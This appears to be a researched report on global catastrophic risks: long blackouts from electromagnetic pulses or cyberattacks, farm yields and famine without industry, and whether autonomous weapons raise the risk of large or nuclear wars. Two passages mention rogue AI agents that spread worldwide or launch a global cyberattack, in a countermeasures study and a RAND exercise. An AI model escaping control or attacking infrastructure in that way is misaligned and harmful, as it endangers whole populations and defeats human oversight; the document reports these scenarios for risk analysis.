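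EPRI's fuller study, published in April 2019, found that the two pulses together could black out a region, but not the whole country for months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. EPRI expected very little transformer damage and recovery times like those after other large blackouts. But for those recovery times, it assumed that utilities had protected their equipment against the fast pulse, and nobody had hardened the American grid, according to the 2019 review. EPRI was also unsure how damaged control equipment would behave.

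The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that the grid would remain unprotected if the government relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI's Randy Horton acknowledged that the institute had studied only the transmission system, whereas a real electromagnetic pulse "would hit everything", including power stations. A long blackout over part of a continent therefore remains possible.

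A blackout of every continent is much less likely. In an example from EPRI, the pulse from one explosion affects a circle of about 7.8 million square kilometres, although it weakens towards the edge. The world's land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres, so at least 18 such circles would be needed even if none of their area overlapped or fell on the sea. The real number would be much higher. Very few countries have enough long-range missiles to attempt this, and any that tried would destroy its own food supply. Moersdorf and colleagues themselves say that the effects of such pulses in a nuclear war would fall mainly on the warring countries and their neighbours.

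A state has a more plausible reason to set off one or two high-altitude nuclear explosions than to set off enough for a worldwide electromagnetic pulse. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* suggests that a government might want to take away an enemy's advantage in digital systems or space without directly killing anyone. The only serious discussion of a worldwide pulse seems to be in Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which considered it as a last resort against an AI that had spread around the world. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found neither the pulse nor the alternatives reliable.

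### How long would repairs take?

How long a blackout lasts depends largely on how many big transformers fail. Manufacturers build most of them to order. In normal conditions, according to the 2019 review, the wait is 12 to 24 months for one made in the United States and nearly three years for one from abroad. The review puts world production at fewer than 100 a year. Peter Vincent Pry, who campaigned for protection of the grid, put it at about 200 in *The EMP Threat* (2015). He counted about 2,000 of the largest type in the United States.

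At Pry's rate of production, the world's factories would need 18 months to replace 300 transformers and ten years to replace all 2,000, even if no other country ordered any. If only a few failed, spares might be enough. These production figures are old, but the repairs in the Gulf and Ukraine show that grid equipment is still in short supply. A worldwide loss would be harder to repair than a national one because the transformer factories would have no power either.

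Solar storms drive similar currents through transformers, so research on them offers some evidence. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates that even a once-in-10,000-years storm would leave only about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years. This evidence is weak, because reviewers found flaws in the paper's model and, by its own account, its predictions for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The model also leaves out the fast pulse, which the Sun does not produce. Still, the study does not support the idea that overheated transformers alone would black out whole continents.

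### Cyberattack

A cyberattack could reach distant countries much more easily than a pulse, but its effects would probably not last as long. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, but power grids kept running. Most organisations recovered within days because the machines were undamaged.

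To keep the power off for months, an attacker would have to make equipment destroy itself or stop operators from restoring their software. According to the 2019 review, the computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, destroyed between 10% and 20% of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it was designed for one type of controller at one kind of plant. When hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand, which they could do because the grid was not fully automated.

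Manual control is becoming less common. American utilities were spending more than $1.4 billion a year on replacing manual equipment with computerised controls, according to the 2019 review. The review also cites a 2018 US government alert about Russian intrusions into power and water systems. The political scientist Thomas Rid, however, wrote that no cyberattack had ever killed a person or destroyed a building. His claim about deaths is now out of date, because in 2025 a London hospital trust concluded that an attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death, though this is still far less harm than a famine would cause.

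The world has many separate power grids. North America has several, and Japan, Australia, Britain and continental Europe each have their own. A failure can cascade through one grid in minutes, but it cannot spread to a grid with no connection to it. To black out the whole world, attackers would therefore need to gain access to many utilities with different equipment, and keep that access secret until they were ready to strike everywhere. The main weakness in this protection is shared software, because the same flaw could exist in thousands of plants.

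AI could reduce the skilled labour that cyberattacks require. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

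That makes a large attack more plausible than it was in 2019, but it doesn't show that an AI could keep a continent's power off. An attacker who breaks into a power plant's computers still needs detailed knowledge of the plant to wreck a turbine, and defenders can use the same models to repair flaws. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, they needed to find out who was responsible. The exercise assumed the attack could happen, so it is better evidence of how governments might respond than of whether such an attack is possible.

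### Satellites and undersea cables

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. Accidents, including those caused by anchors and fishing gear, break them perhaps 150 to 200 times a year, and traffic usually takes another route until a ship repairs the cable. When a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in 2022, reconnecting the main island took about five weeks. Damage from a coordinated attack could take much longer to repair because there are few cable ships, and they might have to work in a war zone.

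Satellites provide navigation and precise time signals to ships, aircraft, phone networks and some power grids. An American nuclear test in 1962 left radiation that disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Thousands more are there now. Losing satellites or cables would disrupt payments and shipping, which could interrupt food supplies. But it would not stop tractors or fertiliser factories, and countries could fall back on radio, land lines and paper. These losses would matter most if they delayed repairs to more essential infrastructure.

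### How much would farms grow without industry?

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled how a worldwide blackout would affect wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell, they combined yields from around 2010 with data on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, temperature, moisture and soil. No global map of farm machinery existed, so they inferred machinery use from how farmers till the soil. They left out cells with less than 100 hectares of a crop, which removed between 44% and 72% of the data points but no more than 3.2% of production.

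The model is a form of regression suited to quantities that cannot fall below zero. It assumes that yields follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with many low values and a few high ones, and that the average yield μ depends on the inputs *x* as follows:

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₚ*x*ₚ.

The coefficients β, estimated from the data, measure the effect of each input. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the effects multiply. In the model, going from the highest level of nitrogen to none cuts wheat yields by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides cuts them by 39%. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34%, of its yield. The model was fitted to 80% of the cells and performed reasonably well on the other 20%.

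The researchers then changed the inputs to represent a world without industry. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop, but farmers can still use stored supplies. The world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground, measured as oil equivalent, and farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so tractors can keep working. Nitrogen fertiliser falls to about 12% of normal, and pesticides fall by a similar proportion. From the second year, there is no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide. Cattle pull the ploughs, one for every five hectares, and their manure supplies about eight kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

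| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. The regions that use the most machinery and chemicals lose the most. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% later, while Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. Losses reach 75% in parts of central Europe and some other major farming regions. Africa loses about 26% on average in both periods, which is the smallest later loss of any continent. Many African farms already use few inputs and would see little change, but the average loss would still be severe for countries where many people are already hungry.

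### What the model leaves out

Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would be larger than they estimated, because they had no global data on seeds, farmers' skills, tools or the health of working animals. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from these plants may perform poorly. Modern cattle have not been bred or trained to pull ploughs. An earlier study assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, a fall of about 60%.

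The model might also exaggerate some effects. It compares places that use many inputs with places that use few, and the first group usually has better seeds, roads and training too. Some of the yield attributed to fertiliser may come from these other advantages, which would not all disappear with the electricity. In the model, however, rice yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is almost certainly wrong and makes the predicted loss for rice too small.

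The model's most important assumption is that some supplies would still reach farmers, and some food would still reach people, after the power fails. Without that transport, a good harvest in one region would do little to feed a city in another.

### From harvests to meals

A fall of 45% in yields does not necessarily mean 45% less to eat, because people now eat only part of what farms grow. A rough estimate is

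food per person = harvest × (1 − yield loss) × (1 − share for animals and fuel) × (1 − share wasted).

The world grows roughly 6,000 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day. Suppose 40% goes to animal feed, biofuel and other uses, and people waste a third of the rest. The table applies the same yield loss to all crops and leaves out meat, milk and fish.

| Situation | Yield loss | Used for animals and fuel | Kilocalories per person per day |
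|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0% | 40% | 2,400 |
| No industry, same habits | 45% | 40% | 1,320 |
| No industry, all crops for people | 45% | 0% | 2,200 |
| Pre-industrial yields, all crops for people | 60% | 0% | 1,600 |

A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day on average. If everyone stopped feeding crops to animals and shared food equally, the world could just about feed itself after losing 45% of its harvest. At a 60% loss, there would be enough for about three-quarters of humanity. The outcome therefore depends as much on how people use the harvest as on how much of it they lose. Waste is especially uncertain because hungry people throw away less food, but more spoils without refrigeration and transport.

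Countries would not be affected equally. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the yield losses after stocks run out to estimate the effect on trade in the same four crops. Its model of the trade network uses data from 2022 and cuts all of a country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. In the model, most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their food imports, although the typical loss for wheat was 20% to 30%. Most kept the same main trading partners.

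A country that imports half of its 2,400 kilocalories per person a day would have about 1,490 left if its own harvest fell by 26%, the African average, and its imports fell by half. If imports stopped, it would have about 890, less than half of what people need. A country whose farms use very little fertiliser could therefore still suffer a famine because farms abroad produced less.

Imports might well stop. The trade model assumes that countries short of food will keep exporting the same share of their harvests. Many governments would probably ban exports instead, and ships might lack fuel. Jehn and colleagues did not model these wider disruptions, but they found that the wheat trade network collapses if the 10% to 20% of countries that export the most drop out. A blackout confined to North America and Europe could therefore cause hunger on other continents.

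### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The best-known forecast of deaths from a long blackout, that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year, can be traced back no further than a novel, *One Second After*, in which an electromagnetic pulse leaves 90% of the population dead after a year. At a hearing in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy of the book and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired the congressional commission on such pulses, replied that it was "in the correct range", according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

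Graham's brief reasoning was that ten per cent of the population would be 30 million people, about as many as he thought the country could support with a basically rural economy. He also said nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million.

People then repeated the figure without mentioning the novel. In May 2015, Pry told Congress that a pulse or solar storm could kill up to nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. Two months later, the former CIA director James Woolsey told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two-thirds and 90%, and credited the commission's 2008 report, according to Power Magazine's *Expert*. The 2019 review checked the commission's reports and the testimony but found no published model behind the 90% figure and could not confirm a primary source. The passage it quotes from the 2008 report says only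 that "many people will die". The review seems to have missed the exchange about the novel, but that exchange contains no model either.

Graham's arithmetic is also doubtful. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, roughly a tenth of its 2008 population. By 1900 it had 76 million, a quarter of the 2008 population, though hardly any farms had electricity, tractors or synthetic fertiliser. The 1900 figure may be too optimistic in the short run, because the country then had millions of working horses and mules, and nearly 40% of Americans lived on farms, against less than 2% today.

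People can eat stored food, so the number a country can feed in the long run does not determine how many die in the first year. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated that American food stocks could feed the whole population for 21 to 22 months, even starting in September, when stocks are lowest. This assumes that people eat 2,100 kilocalories a day, waste much less food, and use no crops for animal feed or fuel. Much of that food is corn and soybeans stored far from the cities, and Graham's commission estimated that an average city holds about three days' supply. Whether millions starved would therefore depend mainly on whether trucks and trains could still run.

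A year without power across the United States could kill millions of people, and water would run short before food. When Iraq lost essential services in 1991, the health effects killed 0.6% of its population that year by the highest published estimate, but the country still had vehicles, fuel and some outside aid. A death toll of 90% would require almost every attempt to move water, food and people to fail for a year, and nobody has shown why that would happen.

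### Would famine mean collapse or extinction?

A worldwide famine of this kind would easily count as a global catastrophe, and it could bring down civilisation if the power stayed off. World food reserves usually last only four to seven months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, so governments would have little time to start rationing and move people back to farm work. Tractors would still have fuel for the first harvest without power, and the researchers suggest using that year to build wagons and hand tools and to teach older farming methods. A government that spent the year fighting over the remaining fuel would be far worse off in the second year.

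Even much larger losses need not cause extinction. If the worst regional loss, 75%, applied everywhere, the calculation above would still leave 1,000 kilocalories per person a day, enough to feed nearly four billion people if the food went only to them. Farmers fed about 1.6 billion people in 1900, before factories made nitrogen fertiliser. Fighting over food and transport failures could push the number of survivors far lower, but to threaten the species they would have to kill people almost everywhere, including in farming communities that grow their own food with few purchased supplies. The famine would also ease as the population fell, whereas an autonomous weapon could keep searching for survivors.

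Research on resilient foods, which people could produce after a disaster that stopped normal farming, offers limited help against a loss of infrastructure. Richards found that the United States could replace all its crops with edible bacteria grown on natural gas. This would use about 16% of the country's annual gas production and 6% of its electricity, and the factories would cost about $530 billion. The plan might work after a disaster that killed crops but left industry intact. If infrastructure were lost instead, the crops would survive but the factories would have no electricity.

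Without industry, people could still eat the grain now fed to animals, slaughter most livestock, and grow more beans and other plants that need no nitrogen fertiliser. Moersdorf and colleagues also mention extracting nutrients from leaves, which needs little technology, though research on it is at an early stage. Local crop varieties that grow well without chemicals may be the most valuable resource, but there might not be enough seed to plant all the world's current farmland.

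## Do autonomous weapons make large wars more likely or more deadly?

Most of the disasters described so far would have to begin with a war between major powers, since nobody else could build drones by the billion or cut the power on several continents. If autonomous weapons made such wars more likely, they could endanger humanity even if they killed few people directly. The evidence suggests that uncrewed weapons lead to more small clashes and that governments usually keep those clashes small. But nearly all of this evidence comes from remote-controlled drones and from wargames, so it is a weak guide to what would happen between fully autonomous forces.

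### Does sending machines make it easier to start a war?

A government that sends soldiers abroad faces political pressure at home when they die. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons remove much of this pressure. A strong state could invade a weak one with few losses, and two equally strong states might risk small clashes that later grow. They make the generous assumption that the weapons would kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Better engineering would not solve this problem, because attacking becomes politically easier as machines become able to replace more soldiers. They also expect that states unable to kill an invader's soldiers would turn to terrorism and assassination instead.

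The political scientist Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, reaches a similar conclusion from bargaining theory, which treats war as a failure to agree on a deal that would have spared both sides the fighting. Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1. A thinks it would win a war with probability *p*, B thinks A's chance is only *q*, and fighting would cost them *a* and *b*. A will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will give up any share below *q* + *b*, so a peaceful deal exists only if

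*p* − *q* ≤ *a* + *b*.

Suppose side A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war, while side B thinks A's chance is 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If each side expects fighting to bring losses equal to 10% of the value of what is in dispute, the combined losses of 20% are larger than the gap, and the two sides can settle. If machines halve those losses to 5% each, the total falls to 10% and no deal satisfies both. Reducing the losses from war therefore turns some disagreements that used to end in negotiation into fighting.

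Gartzke expects war to become more frequent and less decisive as machines replace soldiers. A state that keeps fighting while its soldiers die shows how much it cares about the outcome, but a state that loses machines mainly shows that it can afford more of them. He also thinks armies would be more tempted to attack civilians, because those attacks would still hurt the other side.

Russia's leaders hope to save soldiers. According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the Russian military wants uncrewed systems to replace soldiers rather than support them. But the war in Ukraine does not support the theory well. Russia invaded with a conventional army and has kept fighting despite enormous losses, so the fear of casualties did not restrain it much. Drones have not kept deaths low either, because both sides have them and they cause most of the casualties.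 The theory fits a war between a country with a robotic army and one without, but nobody has yet fought such a war on a large scale.

Surveys also give mixed results. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research in which Americans supported sending drones more readily than crewed aircraft. But RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the largest effect. The dissertation also models a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can encourage an attack by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefit of fighting, but each effect is small and uncertain.

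### How governments react when they lose a drone

The best argument on the other side is that a country is under less pressure to retaliate when it loses a drone than when it loses a crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

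Lin-Greenberg tested this difference with wargames. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional country shooting down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three had lost a crewed plane and the four people on board. The scenarios were otherwise the same.

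All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or moving the flights farther from the border. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so if the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of this split would have been one in 35, which is fairly strong evidence for so small an experiment. However, the players faced no live opponent, and they were planning for a military commander, whereas a president in a real crisis would also have to think about voters.

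Real incidents mostly fit the pattern. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million in June 2019, and the United States replied with a cyberattack. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone." The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. But Trump also said he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. No fighting followed when China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, an act Washington called unlawful, or when a Russian fighter forced an American Reaper drone into the Black Sea in 2023.

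The loss of a crew doesn't usually lead to war either. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States sent a large fleet but did not attack. A Chinese pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane in 2001, and the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy. Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, and Russia did not attack Turkey itself. Drones may therefore somewhat reduce a risk that is already low, but only when a government loses its own machine. Governments would probably react very differently if someone else's machine killed their people.

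Lin-Greenberg now accepts both sides of the argument. He said that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations but generally make those confrontations less intense, according to a description of his talk in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. The overall danger depends on which effect is larger. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each would become a major war, the expected number of major wars would rise by half.

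### Clashes at machine speed

Autonomous weapons might leave people no time to exercise restraint. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns for a ban, illustrates the danger in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* with the example of two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011 their pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print book about flies from around $50 to almost $23.7 million before anyone noticed. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program always set its price just below the other's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first. Each rule was sensible on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round, which is enough to take it from $50 to more than $23 million in 55 rounds.

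Sharkey fears that rival weapons could interact in the same way. Each side keeps its combat software secret, so nobody can test how the two programs will respond to each other. He imagines a war in 2040 that begins when a faulty sensor leads a Russian robot tank to shoot down an airliner. Twenty-two minutes later, robot armies are approaching several capitals and no leader knows why.

The story is fiction, and the comparison with booksellers has limits. A price can rise without end, but weapons run out of ammunition and fuel, and armies can program them to stop after a certain number of shots. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", a term that recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Stock exchanges have had a similar problem with trading software and now suspend trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but no comparable authority could halt two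 hostile armies at once.

In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems caused escalation that no player intended. The scenario had China as the dominant power in Asia, with the United States, Japan and South Korea trying to balance it and autonomous forces on all sides. Players switched their machines to different levels of autonomy to show their resolve. People died in the game, although the designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring much. The first deaths "really raised the temperature", the researcher Yuna Wong recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The wargame study also warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate.

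One game can show that such escalation is possible but not how often it would happen. Unlike Lin-Greenberg's games, this one had no crewed version of the same crisis for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the machines. Still, the two sets of games together suggest that uncrewed forces limit escalation as long as only machines are lost and people have time to decide, but no longer limit it once someone dies.

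Accidents between uncrewed forces are most likely where many of them operate close together. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a game about a crisis in the South China Sea in which the American and Chinese fleets both included many uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* explains that the existing rules for avoiding collisions assume a vessel has a crew; one requires a lookout. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* adds that governments do not yet agree on which actions against an uncrewed vessel justify a military response.

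Commanders know about these risks, which should reduce them. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects American leaders, wary of escalation, to limit fully autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying advanced mines. Commanders might abandon that caution within the first weeks of a war, when jamming would cut the links to human operators and each side would fear reacting too slowly.

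### Hidden attackers and cheap weapons

An autonomous drone needs no radio link that investigators could trace to its operator, so a state might attack with one and deny it. The victim might then blame the wrong country, or use the doubt as an excuse not to retaliate. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities and halved the country's output. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, but neither bombed it in response. Investigators in Ukraine have learned a lot from drone wreckage, so an attacker cannot count on staying hidden.

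Cheap drones allow more groups to fight. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). Drones also let a small state threaten targets that it once needed an expensive air force to reach. This probably means more conflicts, though most would be local.

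Small states can also use cheap weapons to defend themselves. In Ukraine, drones and constant surveillance have led to heavy losses in massed tank attacks. The United States hopes to do something similar at sea. According to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has said he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month if China attacks, to give other forces time to arrive. If China's leaders believed this plan would work, they would be less likely to invade. However, the Belfer Center expects better counter-drone technology to limit what cheap expendable drones can achieve. RAND's wargame also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, possibly because an attacker who kills soldiers can expect the soldiers' government to respond.

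It is therefore uncertain whether autonomous weapons help attackers or defenders more. The answer could differ by place, since a drone that stops tanks crossing a field is also useful for a first strike on airfields. If both sides believe that the first strike would decide a war, each has a reason to start one.

### How a small war could draw in great powers

Kempkey and colleagues examined wars that do not start between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars, in which outside states support opposing sides. They describe three ways AI could help such wars cause a war between great powers.

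**A proxy war can grow** into a war between great powers if they support opposite sides and their forces come into contact, or if an alliance obliges one of them to join. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most dangerous current case, because a Chinese clash with Philippine ships could activate the Philippines' defence treaty with the United States. An autonomous weapon might escalate such a conflict by mistaking a great power's ship or aircraft for a local target.

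**Distant wars damage relations between countries.** Countries change protectors. Three military governments in the Sahel, for example, expelled French troops and turned to Russia. New protectors make promises that rivals may want to test. AI-generated disinformation makes it harder for governments to know what happened and to trust each other in a crisis.

**Armies test weapons and rivals copy them.** China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russia's drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia, Iran and others share what they learn in Ukraine. Other governments then buy similar weapons to keep up.

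Their model of the proxy route can be written as

great-power wars = smaller wars × *i* × *e* × (1 − *d*),

where *i* is the share of smaller wars that draw in great powers on opposing sides, *e* is the share of those that create serious pressure to escalate, and *d* is the share of those crises that governments defuse. Suppose there are 100 smaller wars, with *i* at 30%, *e* at 20% and *d* at 95%. The model then predicts 0.3 great-power wars. If *d* falls to 90%, it predicts 0.6. When governments defuse nearly every crisis, a slight decline in their success can double the danger, so faster weapons and worse information could matter a great deal even if most crises still ended peacefully.

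The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which suggests that proxy wars rarely escalate that far. Kempkey and colleagues reply that governments barely managed some of those crises, even with hours to do it. The record is also limited evidence of safety. If there were 50 independent proxy wars and none escalated, the chance of escalation could still have been nearly 6% per war, because at that rate 50 wars in a row would pass without escalation about one time in 20. Korea may not even belong among the wars that didn't escalate. Chinese and American troops fought each other there for more than two years, and Soviet pilots fought American ones while both governments kept quiet about it.

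Some of their other claims are less convincing. They write that India and Pakistan now have rival great powers behind them for the first time, but in the 1971 war the Soviet Union supported India while the United States and China supported Pakistan, and the war stayed regional. They acknowledge that arms races do not reliably cause wars and that today's military spending on AI may not be an arms race. They are confident that smaller wars spread military AI and raise the risk of a great-power war, but they think the increase may be small and do not estimate the baseline risk.

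### How many people could a conventional world war kill?

The First World War killed about 10 million soldiers and perhaps seven million civilians, or roughly 1% of humanity. The Second killed between 60 and 80 million people, about 3%. A war that killed the same share today would be by far the deadliest event in history, with about 250 million deaths, but around eight billion people would survive. The world had more people in 1950 than in 1939, despite the losses of the Second World War.

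Bombing caused surprisingly few of the deaths.

| Strategic bombing in the Second World War | Approximate civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Germany | 350,000–600,000 |
| Japan, including the two atomic bombs | 330,000–500,000 |
| Britain | 60,000 |

These campaigns together account for 1% to 2% of the war's deaths, and adding bombing in other countries would not raise the share much. Firebombing could be very deadly in some conditions. In one night in March 1945, about 280 American planes killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo, a largely wooden city. But far more people died from ground fighting, massacres, hunger and disease. The German siege of Leningrad alone killed between 600,000 and a million civilians, mostly by starvation, which is probably more than were killed by all the bombs dropped on Germany.

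Precise weapons could reduce some of this killing. By a commonly quoted American estimate, bombers in the Second World War had to drop about 9,000 bombs to be confident of hitting one building-sized target, and most of those that missed fell on whatever was nearby. A single modern guided weapon can often hit the same target. Yet accuracy spares civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them. In Sudan, armed forces have used drones against markets and hospitals. A siege also kills in the same way whether or not the besieging army has accurate weapons.

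Autonomous weapons might make a world war deadlier mainly by prolonging it. Wars sometimes end because soldiers will no longer fight, as in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918. An army of machines would not mutiny, so a government could keep fighting as long as its factories worked. Its enemy would then have more reason to attack factories, power stations and the people who work in them. Fewer soldiers but more civilians might die, and the total death toll would depend on how long food, water and medicine kept reaching civilians.

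### Why the largest wars matter most

Some past wars were a thousand times as deadly as a typical one, so the average size of a war is almost meaningless. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s that small wars are common, large ones are rare, and enormous ones are not nearly as rare as one might expect. Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed. Human height doesn't follow it, since nobody is even ten times as tall as the average person.

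For wars that kill at least *m* people, the share that kill more than *x* is roughly

(*m* / *x*)ᵏ.

In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimated *k* at about 0.53, using battle deaths from 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. With *k* rounded to 0.5, a war ten times as large is about a third as likely. A hundred wars that each killed at least 10,000 people would divide up as follows.

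| Deaths in each war | Number of wars | Average deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 68 | 32,000 | 2 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 22 | 320,000 | 7 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 7 | 3.2 million | 22 million |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2 | 32 million | 64 million |
| More than 100 million | 1 | no stable average | more than 100 million |

The two wars in the fourth row kill twice as many people as the 97 smaller ones combined. Someone who had seen only those 97 would badly underestimate how destructive war can be.

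The last row needs caution, because no war has ever killed more than 100 million people. If the curve continued without limit, far beyond the data, about one in 900 of these wars would kill everyone alive. But the formula was fitted to past battles and leaves out the practical obstacles to killing people everywhere, which would surely make the largest wars rarer than it predicts.

Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether war has declined. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it has. The share of people who die in war has fallen greatly since 1945, and he credits trade, democracy, international institutions and changing attitudes. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied that the largest wars are so rare that several quiet decades are weak evidence of a decline. Clauset calculated that the peace between great powers would have to last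 another 100 to 140 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began. Céline Cunen and colleagues, however, analyzed wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found in 2020 that wars had probably become less deadly from about 1950.

Pinker's critics have shown only that the long peace could be luck. The number of conflicts doesn't settle the question either. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. But there are far more states now than there were then, and most of the conflicts were small.

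Richardson's curve also shows that a small change in *k* could determine whether autonomous weapons lead to more very large wars. Suppose they doubled the number of wars but made each one less likely to grow, so that *k* rose from 0.5 to 0.6. The share of wars that kill more than 10 million people would then halve, so the number of such wars would stay the same. If *k* rose by less, that number would increase. Clauset's estimate of *k* is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, so nobody could detect a rise of 0.1 without observing many more wars.

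## Could attacks on military technology set off a nuclear war?

Attacks on military technology could cause a war between great powers to turn nuclear. Armed forces use many of the same bombers, radars, satellites and computer networks for both conventional and nuclear operations. A government that lost them might believe that a nuclear attack was coming and launch its nuclear missiles before they too were destroyed. Ukraine and India have both attacked such targets without provoking nuclear retaliation, but neither came close to destroying its enemy's ability to retaliate.

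Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms. They describe six ways AI could add to the danger. Machines could take over launch decisions, or the speed of AI-assisted war could leave leaders too little time to think. AI could fail in the power grids and other systems that nuclear forces depend on. False information could mislead governments in a crisis, and hackers could use AI to break into command networks. Better surveillance could also expose weapons that used to be safe from attack.

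### Why a state might fire early

A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Most of these weapons are on submarines, on trucks, or in hardened silos. If both sides have such a force, neither gains much by attacking first, because the surviving weapons could still destroy the attacker's cities. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the United States and the Soviet Union both came to have such forces. The United States had a large nuclear lead in the 1940s and 1950s. As the lead shrank, both countries built forces that could survive a first strike, and from the early 1960s each relied on the threat of mutual ruin to prevent a nuclear war. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

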